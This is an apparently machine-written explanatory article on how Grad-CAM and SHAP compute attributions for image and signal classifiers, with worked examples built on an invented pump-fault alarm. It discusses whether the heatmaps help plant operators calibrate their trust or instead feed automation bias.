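# Grad-CAM and SHAP explanations for image and signal classifiers, and whether they build operator trust

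## What do these explanations show, and what counts as operator trust?

Grad-CAM and SHAP explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its share in that prediction. Software then usually draws the numbers as colours over the image or sensor record. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) presented Grad-CAM, in *Grad-CAM*, for neural networks that process images. Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented SHAP, which works on many kinds of model, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Engineers have since applied Grad-CAM to machinery. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024), a review, lists several systems that use it to diagnose bearing faults, some of them from vibration signals. Developers often propose such displays for control rooms, arguing that operators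 will trust a model whose reasons they can see.

In an invented example, five sensors on a cooling-water pump in a process plant record vibration, bearing temperature, motor current, discharge pressure and flow. A classifier processes the last minute of data from all five, and during a night shift it flags a bearing fault. A heatmap below the alarm shows two seconds of the vibration trace in red and everything else in blue. The operator can switch to the standby pump (which disturbs production), send a technician, or let the pump run and watch it. The rest of this section uses this example to establish what the heatmap contributes to that decision.

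### From sensor traces to a class score

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For a pump, these might be "normal", "bearing fault" and "cavitation" (vapour bubbles forming and collapsing in the pump). Developers collect labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. What the model learns therefore depends on where the labels came from. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025) describes three classifiers trained on five sensor readings, with labels that came from applying a fixed and an adaptive threshold to those same readings. An answer was therefore correct if it agreed with the thresholds, which is weaker evidence of the pump's condition than what a mechanic finds after opening it.

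Grad-CAM applies to convolutional neural networks, whose convolutional layers slide small filters along their input. Each filter is a short pattern of weights. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the input values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum, called an activation, is high where the input resembles the filter's pattern. One filter's activations, arranged by position, form a feature map, which is a grid for an image and a row for a single sensor trace. Later layers take earlier feature maps as input and respond to larger and more complicated patterns, but their maps still preserve position, so an activation near the left end of the row belongs to an early part of the trace.

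The rest of the network uses the last feature maps to compute one number for each class, the class score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Grad-CAM explains the score before that step, so its heatmap covers the evidence for one class, while the percentage on the operator's screen also depends on the scores of the other classes. For example, if the scores are 4 for "bearing fault", 2 for "cavitation" and 1 for "normal", softmax gives the bearing fault a probability of about 84%. If the cavitation score were 0 instead, that probability would rise to about 94%, even though the bearing fault's own score would still be 4.

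The last ingredient is the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when one activation changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. If raising an activation by 0.01 lifts the score from 4.00 to 4.03, the gradient there is 3. The gradient describes only small changes, so it may be a poor guide to how the score would change if the activation were removed altogether.

### What the heatmap covers

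An attribution is a number assigned to one part of an input (a pixel, a region, a channel, a time window) to represent its contribution to one prediction. A saliency map is a set of attributions drawn over the image or signal, usually as a heatmap. Grad-CAM computes attributions from feature maps and gradients. SHAP replaces parts of the input with values from reference data and compares the outputs. Both methods can also be applied to signals. *Knowledge-Augmented Explainable and Interpretable Learning for Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) explains that the usual heatmap software can treat a time series much as it treats an image.

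Both methods explain one prediction of one model. Retraining the model may change the map for the same minute of data, even if the alarm stays the same.

The map also doesn't show whether the alarm is right, because the methods attribute a mistaken score as readily as a correct one. In the pump case, a loose sensor cable could have produced the two-second burst. An accurate map would still mark those two seconds, because the score depended on them, even though the bearing was fine. Selvaraju and colleagues consider it a strength of Grad-CAM that it reveals reasonable explanations for seemingly unreasonable predictions. This helps a developer look for the source of an error, but a reasonable explanation of a wrong alarm may mislead an operator who does not yet know that there is an error.

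The map also doesn't show what caused the fault. An attribution relates an input to a score, and a bearing can fail because of poor lubrication, misalignment or age without any of these appearing in the five channels. The map gives little information even about the model. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, Müller (2024) points out that the maps can show where the relevant area is but not what the model does with it. For example, the red band on the vibration trace doesn't show whether the height of the burst, its frequency or the silence just before it mattered.

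### Faithful and plausible

A more basic failure occurs when an explanation marks parts of the input that the model hardly used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about models that process language, but its distinction between faithful and plausible explanations applies to any explanation. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people.

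Suppose the heatmap marks the vibration burst, and a vibration engineer finds that sensible because damaged bearings knock. If the score actually depended on a ripple in the motor current, the map is plausible but unfaithful. Now suppose the heatmap marks a flat stretch of the temperature trace, which makes no sense to anyone in the control room. If the score did depend on that stretch, the map is faithful and reveals a bad model. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

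Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspection, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Asking experts whether a heatmap looks right therefore measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg list the SHAP paper among works that do not clearly separate the two, and Lundberg and Lee do present agreement with human intuition in user studies as a merit of their method.

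Better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights than without them, because the odd-looking ones would warn them of a likely error, but every highlight would misrepresent what the model used. A faithful explanation can also be useless to someone with only forty seconds to spare. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model and must lose something, so they ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

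### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard account in automation research, defines trust as an attitude. It is the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as how an operator responds to an alarm. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting how often people accept or override advice.

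An operator's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. In Lee and See's scheme, beliefs about the automation shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. One operator may trust a system but lack the time to use it, while another may trust it only moderately but follow it because they have even less confidence in their own reading of the traces. *Trust Us* compares Lee and See's definition with a rival one that treats trust as an intention. It links attitude and intention through risk, with people weighing their attitude against the danger they perceive before deciding whether to depend on the system. Operators with the same questionnaire score can therefore behave differently with a spare pump than with the only pump cooling a reactor vessel.

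Lee and See want designers to match operators' trust to what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the automation's capability overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which leads to disuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers can apply the same idea to individual pieces of advice and count how operators respond. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, and overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong.

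A made-up trial shows why acceptance alone settles little. A classifier raises 100 alarms, of which 80 are real.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms accepted (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| False alarms accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| All alarms accepted | 78 | 94 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 82 |

With the heatmap, the operators accept far more alarms and would probably report more trust, but they make exactly as many correct decisions as before. They miss fewer faults and make more needless interventions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each kind of error costs the plant.

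Lee and See add two properties that are directly relevant to heatmaps. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and temporal specificity is how closely it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. A track record can set an operator's general level of trust quite well, but an explanation attached to each alarm is supposed to go further and help the operator see which alarms deserve action.

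### The operator's position

In a working plant, the share of alarms that are real is often much lower than in the made-up trial, because faults are rare. Suppose ten of the roughly 10,000 minutes in a week contain a fault. If the classifier catches all ten but also flags one healthy minute in a hundred, the operator gets about 110 alarms, of which about 100 are false. The operator has limited time to check each alarm while monitoring many other channels and handling other duties, and is responsible for the result either way.

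*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries, warns that alarm errors add to operators' mental load, distract them and can lead to further human error. It also warns that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skill to run equipment without it.

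Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it. Complacency, which is closely related, is the failure to monitor a system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, finds complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Lee and See likewise report that people whose only job was to watch the automation detected nearly all its failures, while people with several tasks and a highly reliable system detected fewer. The multitask experiment gave the same result when repeated with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, so expertise does not obviously protect against complacency. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias and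 to interpret the output correctly.

### The claim that reasons build trust

Both founding papers begin by discussing trust. Selvaraju and colleagues write that building trust requires "transparent" models that explain their predictions, and that once a system performs about as well as people, the purpose of explanations is to establish "appropriate trust and confidence in users". Lundberg and Lee write that correctly interpreting a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust". CISA recommends explainable AI to plant operators for a similar reason, to help people understand and validate outputs.

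Lee and See distinguish information about how well automation performs from information about its process and its purpose, and they advise designers to reveal intermediate results in a form operators can understand. This supports showing operators heatmaps, which look like process information. But their review also includes evidence that more realistic images increased people's trust in a target-detection aid and their reliance on its cues, and that pilots became more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. A coloured overlay on a vibration trace is also a vivid picture, so it might raise trust in the same way, regardless of the quality of the alarm.

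The full claim is that showing operators the reasons for a prediction makes them trust the model, and that this trust makes them better overseers. More trust ordinarily means less checking, so the second part holds only if operators trust the model selectively. Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." A heatmap meets that standard only if it looks different when the alarm is wrong, in a way an operator can recognise under pressure. Heatmaps may not do this, since Müller's review found that saliency maps have often raised people's stated trust without improving how well people and model performed together.

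## How does Grad-CAM compute a heatmap?

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM is easier to follow because its heatmap and class score come from almost the same calculation.

### Class activation mapping

CAM needs a network with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer produces its feature maps, a step called global average pooling reduces each map to its average, and a single layer of weights combines the averages into class scores. Suppose there are only two maps, with averages of 2 and 1, and the weights for "dog" are 3 and −1. The dog score is then 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. The same 5 comes out if one multiplies each whole map by its weight, adds the two maps position by position, and takes the average at the end. In symbols,

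$$S^c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

Here $S^c$ is the score for class $c$, $A_{ij}^k$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of positions in a map, and $w_k^c$ is the weight linking map $k$ to class $c$. The inner sum on the right, $\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$, is the class activation map. Its average is the score, so each cell shows how much that position raised or lowered the score.

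Many image networks of the time instead ended in several fully connected layers, which mix all positions together. To use CAM on three of these networks, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with pooling and a single layer of weights, then retrained the networks on 1.3 million images. Accuracy usually fell by one or two percentage points. The drop was largest for AlexNet, which went from misclassifying 42.6% of images to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers was needed to bring that down to 44.9%. A plant that had already validated such a classifier would have to choose between keeping it without CAM and switching to a modified network it had not yet validated.

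### From gradients to a heatmap

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need for a special ending by using gradients in place of the trained weights. A developer picks a class and a convolutional layer, usually the last one. The network processes the image once, and the software then works backwards from the class score to the chosen layer, which yields a gradient for every activation in every feature map. Averaging the gradients over all positions of a map gives that map's weight:

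$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The symbol $y^c$ stands for the score of class $c$ before softmax, and $\partial y^c/\partial A_{ij}^k$ is its gradient for the activation at row $i$ and column $j$ of map $k$. $Z$ is again the number of positions, and $\alpha_k^c$ is the resulting weight of map $k$ for class $c$. The second formula adds up the weighted maps:

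$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

$A^k$ is the entire feature map $k$. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result, $L^c$, is a grid the same size as the feature maps, and the software enlarges it to the size of the image.

A layer with two maps of four positions each is small enough to work through by hand.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
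|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, activations | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Map 1, gradients | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Map 2, activations | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Map 2, gradients | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Map 1 × its weight (0.2) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Map 2 × its weight (−0.1) | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Heatmap after ReLU | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Map 1's gradients add up to 0.8, and dividing by the four positions gives its weight of 0.2. Map 2's gradients are all −0.1, so its weight is also −0.1. The heatmap marks two corners equally, although the gradient in the bottom right corner is negative, so a slightly higher activation there would have lowered the score. Averaging the gradients loses this information. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) aims to correct this fault.

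If a network has the final layers that CAM requires, every activation in map $k$ has the same gradient, $w_k^c/Z$, so averaging the gradients changes nothing and Grad-CAM's map is CAM's map times a constant (with the negative values removed). On other networks, the gradients vary across the map and the cells no longer add up to the score. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a "partial linearization" of the layers that follow, meaning that it treats a complicated calculation as a simple weighted sum. Grad-CAM requires one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it can explain any output that has a gradient, including a word in an image caption or an answer to a question about a photograph.

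The ReLU step discards evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. They tested the step on a task where software must name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it, and the error rate was about 60% with ReLU and 75% without it. This supports using ReLU to find objects, but the test measured agreement with the object's outline, and the regions a network relies on need not match that outline. In the worked example, the top right corner counted against the class and the bottom left corner had no effect, yet both end up at zero. An operator looking at the blue part of a pump's heatmap therefore can't tell whether it was irrelevant or counted against a bearing fault. The same paper shows that reversing the sign of the gradients produces a map of the regions whose removal would make the network more confident.

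### Resolution

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, but many networks shrink it step by step until the last feature maps measure only 7 by 7. A Grad-CAM heatmap computed from these maps has only 49 values, one for each block of 32 by 32 pixels. It is usually enlarged to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest values. This produces smooth contours but adds no information about the network. Viewers would be less likely to mistake the edge of a red patch for the outline of a crack if they saw 49 flat squares instead. Even the squares would be somewhat too precise, because each activation in a late layer also depends on pixels outside its block.

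A finer grid can help locate objects. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet, an image network, so that its maps grew from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 cells. With five guesses per image, the share of images where no guess had both the right class and a well-placed box fell from 49% to 43%, although the altered network was slightly worse at naming objects. The researchers attributed the gain to the higher resolution. Selvaraju and colleagues also used 14 by 14 grids but still had trouble with bicycles, whose frames may have been too thin for the grid.

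### Choosing the layer and the class

The heatmap depends heavily on which layer the developer chooses. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between capturing complex patterns and locating them precisely. Earlier layers have finer grids, but the earlier the layer, the worse its map locates the object. In a 200-layer network, maps from the earlier groups of layers failed to pick out the cat or the dog in a test photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues judged much of this by eye, referring to the "best looking" visualisations, so the usual advice about layers rests partly on how plausible the maps look, even though a scattered map from an early layer may represent that layer accurately.

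Each class has its own map. Zhou and colleagues show two maps for one photograph of a domed building, with "dome" covering the round upper part and "palace" the flat part below. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network that answers questions about pictures what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for "red" centred on the hydrant's red lower part and the map for "yellow" on its yellow cap. Software normally draws only the map for the predicted class, which on the pump's screen would be "bearing fault". But a map for "cavitation" exists too, and if it marked the same two seconds of vibration, the heatmap would give the operator no reason to prefer one diagnosis to the other.

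### Colour and scale

The colours in a heatmap have no fixed meaning. In one figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks evidence for the class in the Grad-CAM panels, but blue marks it in the neighbouring panels, which show how the score changes when a patch covers part of the image.

Scaling matters more. Before colouring a map, software usually subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so that the values run from 0 to 1. The worked example becomes 1, 0, 0, 1. If all the gradients were a hundred times smaller, the heatmap would hold 0.004 instead of 0.4 but look the same on the screen. Lerma and Lucas (2022) point out in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* that any constant factor disappears at this step. Scaling can also exaggerate small differences. A map whose cells all lie between 0.90 and 1.00 marks nearly the whole image as equally important, but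 after scaling it runs from deep blue to bright red.

Comparing two alarms by their heatmaps is unsafe if the software has scaled each map separately, because the strongest spot in every map gets the same colour, however much the magnitudes differ. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) describes this problem and recommends one scale for a whole set of maps. It sets the top of that scale at the 99th percentile of all values, so that a few extreme cells don't squeeze the rest into the low end. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also warns about outliers, and objects that a scaled value has no natural meaning beyond its size relative to the largest value in the same image. Unusually low values can distort maps too. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) shows CAM maps in which one very negative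 region raised the scaled values everywhere else, until almost the entire image counted as the object. Grad-CAM avoids this distortion if the software applies ReLU before scaling.

### Vivid maps and weak predictions

Scaling is one reason why a bright heatmap can accompany a prediction the network barely supports. In an extreme case, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network was more than 99.99% certain that it showed an airliner. The probabilities of the two animals fell to practically zero, yet the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, but it is also a warning for an operator, because clear, plausible maps appeared for classes that the network had all but ruled out.

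Softmax and averaging both contribute to the effect. With softmax, a class can have a fairly high score but a tiny probability if another class scores much higher. Averaging dilutes strong evidence from a small region, though a heatmap would still show that region vividly. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applied the final layer of several networks to each cell of the last grid separately, before pooling, and recorded which class came first in each cell. On a collection of photographs that classifiers find especially hard, the best of five networks named the right class for 23% of the images, but the right class came first in at least one cell for 57%. The second measure is lenient, since one cell could be right by chance, but the result is consistent with this explanation of averaging.

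Conversely, *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports dark Grad-CAM maps when the network's output is close to 1. There, the output hardly responds to small changes, and the gradients shrink towards zero. Scaling would normally brighten such a map, but software often adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If the map's whole range is smaller than that constant, the map stays dark. Using the score before softmax, as the original method does, should make this less likely. Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use the probability instead, partly because the score is not always accessible in someone else's model.

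The size of the unscaled values may be informative, but a display that scales every map to its own maximum discards it. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues let the software reject a predicted class if the highest value in its map fell below a threshold. Grad-CAM was right in 71% of cases, against 60% for a rival method. These figures count both correct rejections and correctly placed maps, so they don't show how much the threshold contributed.

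### Variants

Most of Grad-CAM's successors keep the second formula and change only how they compute the weights (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022, *Poly-CAM*). Grad-CAM++, by Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted sum of the positive ones, so that the heatmap covers more of a large object, or of several objects of the same class. Lerma and Lucas checked the extra weighting on 10,000 images and found it nearly constant. They conclude that in practice Grad-CAM++ is Grad-CAM without the negative gradients, which some programs called Grad-CAM already omit. In the worked example, leaving them out would raise map 1's weight from 0.2 to 0.25 and map 2's from −0.1 to zero, but the heatmap would be the same after scaling.

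Score-CAM, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), uses no gradients. It masks the image with each feature map and derives the map's weight from the class score that the masked image receives. This addresses a weakness in Grad-CAM's weights. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the feature map with the highest Grad-CAM weight raised the score least when they kept only the region it highlighted. Score-CAM is much slower than Grad-CAM, because the network must process the image once for every feature map, and a late layer may have hundreds. When Wang and colleagues hid half of each image according to the heatmap, the network's confidence dropped by 32% on average with Score-CAM and 48% with Grad-CAM. That comparison favors Score-CAM because it chooses its weights by a similar masking procedure.

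Other methods are designed to produce finer maps. Guided Grad-CAM, from the original paper, multiplies the enlarged heatmap by a map of pixel-level gradients. Layer-CAM and Zoom-CAM combine several layers of the network, but Englebert and colleagues find that the resulting maps contain noise from the gradients. Their own method, Poly-CAM, starts with the coarse map from the last layer and sharpens it with the finer grids of earlier layers, using masking instead of gradients to set the weights.

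### Vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which lack the usual convolutional feature maps. A transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. Its layers repeatedly exchange information between tokens, a process called attention. Some transformers average their patch tokens at the end and apply a single layer of weights, and CAM applies directly to these, as Karjauv notes. Others add a classification token that belongs to no patch, and compute the class scores from that token alone.

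To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, a developer usually drops the classification token, arranges the patch tokens in a grid in their original order, and treats each position in the tokens' lists of numbers as a feature map. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six places inside each layer where the developer could take these values, and two main ways to compute the weights: from the gradients of the patch tokens or from those of the classification token. By the paper's count, one standard transformer can produce well over 100 plausible heatmaps of a single image. In its example, a photograph of a terrier, some maps mark the dog, some mark its surroundings, and some look almost inverted. Maps from the last layer can be nearly blank when the weights come from the patch tokens, because the scores no longer depend on those tokens at that point.

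Attention also weakens the link between a cell and its patch of the image. Karjauv's two transformer-based networks assigned the correct class to at least one background cell in about 90% of images. When he covered the object, this fell to 36–38%, which suggests that much of the evidence in the background cells had come from the object. A red cell in a transformer's heatmap may therefore reflect something elsewhere in the image.

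Researchers seldom say which version they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, and only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on an earlier one. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 13 cited nothing. With so many maps to choose from, an author can pick the most convincing one, even unintentionally, and readers cannot tell. The audit covered two publishers' open collections and one conference's proceedings, so the proportions may differ in engineering journals.

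## How does SHAP divide a prediction among its inputs?

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a group's proceeds among its members when what each member adds depends on who else takes part. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953, and a member's share under it is called their Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee apply the rule to the inputs of a model.

### Sharing a payoff

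Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the employees arrive one at a time, and each receives the profit that their arrival adds. A salesperson who arrives at an empty factory adds nothing, but one who arrives after the machinists may add a great deal. To remove the effect of the order, the rule averages each person's contribution over every possible order of arrival:

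$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ players, $S$ is a group that does not include player $i$, $|S|$ is its size, and $v(S)$ is the payoff the group achieves alone. The term in square brackets is what player $i$ adds to the payoff of group $S$. The fraction is the proportion of arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before player $i$.

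Only this rule satisfies all four of the following conditions, or axioms. The shares add up to the whole payoff (efficiency). Two players who always add the same amount get the same share (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything gets nothing (the null player axiom). If the same players take part in two games, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two games (additivity).

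SHAP's results can match ordinary ideas of fairness. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people a story about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the highest scorer. Shapley's rule averages what each man adds to the winnings over every order in which the three could join the game. The second man adds $4 if he joins before the first and nothing if he joins after, so he gets $2. The first man gets $3 and the third gets nothing. People's most common division agreed with SHAP much better than with the two rival methods. The experiment tested whether people accept the rule when they understand the game completely, and people seldom understand a neural network that well.

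### From players to features

In SHAP, the players are the features of one input, such as sensor readings or regions of an image, and the payoff is the model's output for that input. The letters stand for "SHapley Additive exPlanations". "Additive" means that the explanation is a sum:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i$$

The model's output for input $x$ is $f(x)$, the attribution of feature $i$ is $\phi_i$, and the base value is $\phi_0$, the expected output before any feature is known.

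Lundberg and Lee prove that only one explanation of this additive form has three properties. Local accuracy means that its total equals the model's output, and missingness means that missing features get zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, that feature's attribution does not fall.

This proof is the main theoretical argument for SHAP, but it applies only after someone has defined the game. A company can observe its profit when the machinists stay home, but most classifiers cannot run with a sensor missing, so a developer has to define the game. Chen and colleagues stress that a model is not a game by default and that the axioms hold for whichever game the developer builds from it. Two developers can therefore get different attributions for the same alarm that both satisfy every axiom.

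### A three-sensor alarm

Suppose a small classifier uses a pump's vibration, temperature and discharge pressure to score the pump for a bearing fault from 0 to 1. The background data come from normal operation. With no sensor readings known, the score is 0.10. It is 0.40 with vibration alone, 0.20 with temperature alone and 0.80 with both. Knowing the pressure never changes the score.

| Order | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
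|---|---|---|
| Vibration, then temperature | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Temperature, then vibration | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Pressure adds nothing wherever it comes in the order, so its attribution is 0 and the table can omit it. The three attributions add up to 0.70, the difference between the alarm's score of 0.80 and the base value of 0.10.

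Vibration adds 0.30 to the score on its own, temperature adds 0.10 on its own, and another 0.30 appears only when both are present. The rule divides this joint part equally, so vibration receives 0.30 plus 0.15, or 0.45. An operator could easily misread the 0.45 as the amount by which the score would fall if vibration returned to normal. The score would actually fall by 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.20, because the whole joint part would disappear.

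The division also hides whether part of the score came from the inputs acting together. Suppose a second classifier scores 0.10 with neither reading, 0.55 with vibration alone, 0.35 with temperature alone and 0.80 with both. Each sensor now adds the same amount in either order, and the attributions are again 0.45 and 0.25. If the temperature sensor turned out to be faulty and the true reading was normal, the first classifier's score would drop to 0.40 and the second's only to 0.55. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, only the second classifier would still raise an alarm, even though both had the same attributions.

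### What "absent" means

Software simulates a missing feature by replacing its value with values from background data, the reference inputs that a developer supplies. In the pump example, these might be 100 minutes of normal operation. To find the score "with vibration alone", the software combines the alarm's vibration reading with the temperature and pressure from each normal minute, runs the classifier on all 100 combinations and averages the results. The attributions therefore explain why this minute scored higher than normal minutes, and a different background would give different numbers.

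This is the interventional version of SHAP, also called marginal. It ignores any dependence between the known and the replaced features:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The known features keep their observed values $x_S$, while the others, $X_{\bar S}$, vary as they do in the background data. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. "Interventional" refers to changing the classifier's input values, not the pump itself.

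The conditional version draws replacements only from cases that fit what is already known:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

If high vibration usually comes with a hot bearing, this version fills in mostly high temperatures once the vibration is known to be high. Some of the credit for temperature then moves to vibration. Even a sensor the model ignores can receive credit if its readings are correlated with those of a sensor the model uses. Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version for learning which inputs the model uses, and the conditional version for learning which inputs carry information about its output.

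Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional average, but because conditional averages are hard to estimate, they simplified the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which leads to the interventional version. In Chen and colleagues' example, hardly anyone in a dataset is exactly 5.879 feet tall, so there are few or no matching people to average over. Accepting similar heights requires a definition of "similar", and close matches become rare again when many features are known. A second model can learn to fill in the missing values or to predict the average output directly, but then the explanation also depends on that model's errors. Conditional averages are even harder to estimate for an unusual alarm, because normal operation may contain no minute with comparable vibration.

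For images, developers often use the cruder method of replacing the absent region with grey, black or a blurred version of the picture. Chen and colleagues find these replacements somewhat unsatisfying but accept them when running the model takes a lot of computation.

### Why exact calculation fails for images

Each feature is either present or absent, so $n$ features give $2^n$ subsets. Three sensors give 8 subsets, and 20 features give about a million. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) reports that brute-force calculation handled at most 20 features in 20 seconds in its tests. An image divided into 49 blocks, the number of cells in a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid, has about 563 trillion subsets. A computer that evaluated a million of them per second would need almost 18 years. If each pixel of a 224 by 224 photograph is a feature, the number of subsets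 has more than 15,000 digits.

The structure of some models makes the calculation easy. In a linear model, a feature's interventional attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the background average. For decision trees and combinations of them, the Interventional TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values in time proportional to the size of the model and of the background data. A plant that feeds a few summary statistics from each sensor into such a model could get exact attributions. Convolutional networks have no comparably easy exact method, so software has to approximate their attributions.

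### Four approximations

The SHAP software library includes all four methods in this table. They differ in how much access to the model they need and in where their errors come from.

| Method | Needs from the model | Main cost | Total of the attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Outputs only | Thousands of model evaluations, each repeated over the background data | Matches output minus base value |
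| DeepSHAP | A TensorFlow or PyTorch network | Grows in proportion to the background data | Matches output minus average background output |
| GradientSHAP | Gradients | 200 gradient samples by default | Approaches the difference as samples increase |
| Partition explainer | Outputs only, plus a way to mask regions | 300–500 evaluations recommended for an image | Matches output minus output for the fully masked image |

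KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. The software picks a sample of subsets, obtains the model's output for each, and fits a simple sum in which every present feature contributes a fixed amount. With the right weights on the subsets, those fixed amounts are the Shapley values. For $n$ features, the weight of a subset of size $|S|$ is

$$W(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of subsets of that size. With five sensors, a subset of one or four gets three times the weight of a subset of two or three. The empty and the full subset would get infinite weight, which forces the total to match.

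By default, the library evaluates the model $2n+2{,}048$ times per explanation, which is 2,058 evaluations for five sensors and 102,400 for the 50,176 pixels of a photograph. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for each image of a handwritten digit. The result also varies from run to run because the subsets are sampled at random. Chen and colleagues compared several sampling methods on tree models. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each subset with its complement approached the exact values fastest with 10 and with 79 features. With 280 features, methods that took more samples for the features with the most variable contributions did better.

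Since version 0.47 of the SHAP library, KernelSHAP by default selects ten features for the final fit. This can easily mislead, because in an image divided into 40 regions, at least 30 would get a value of zero even if they affected the score.

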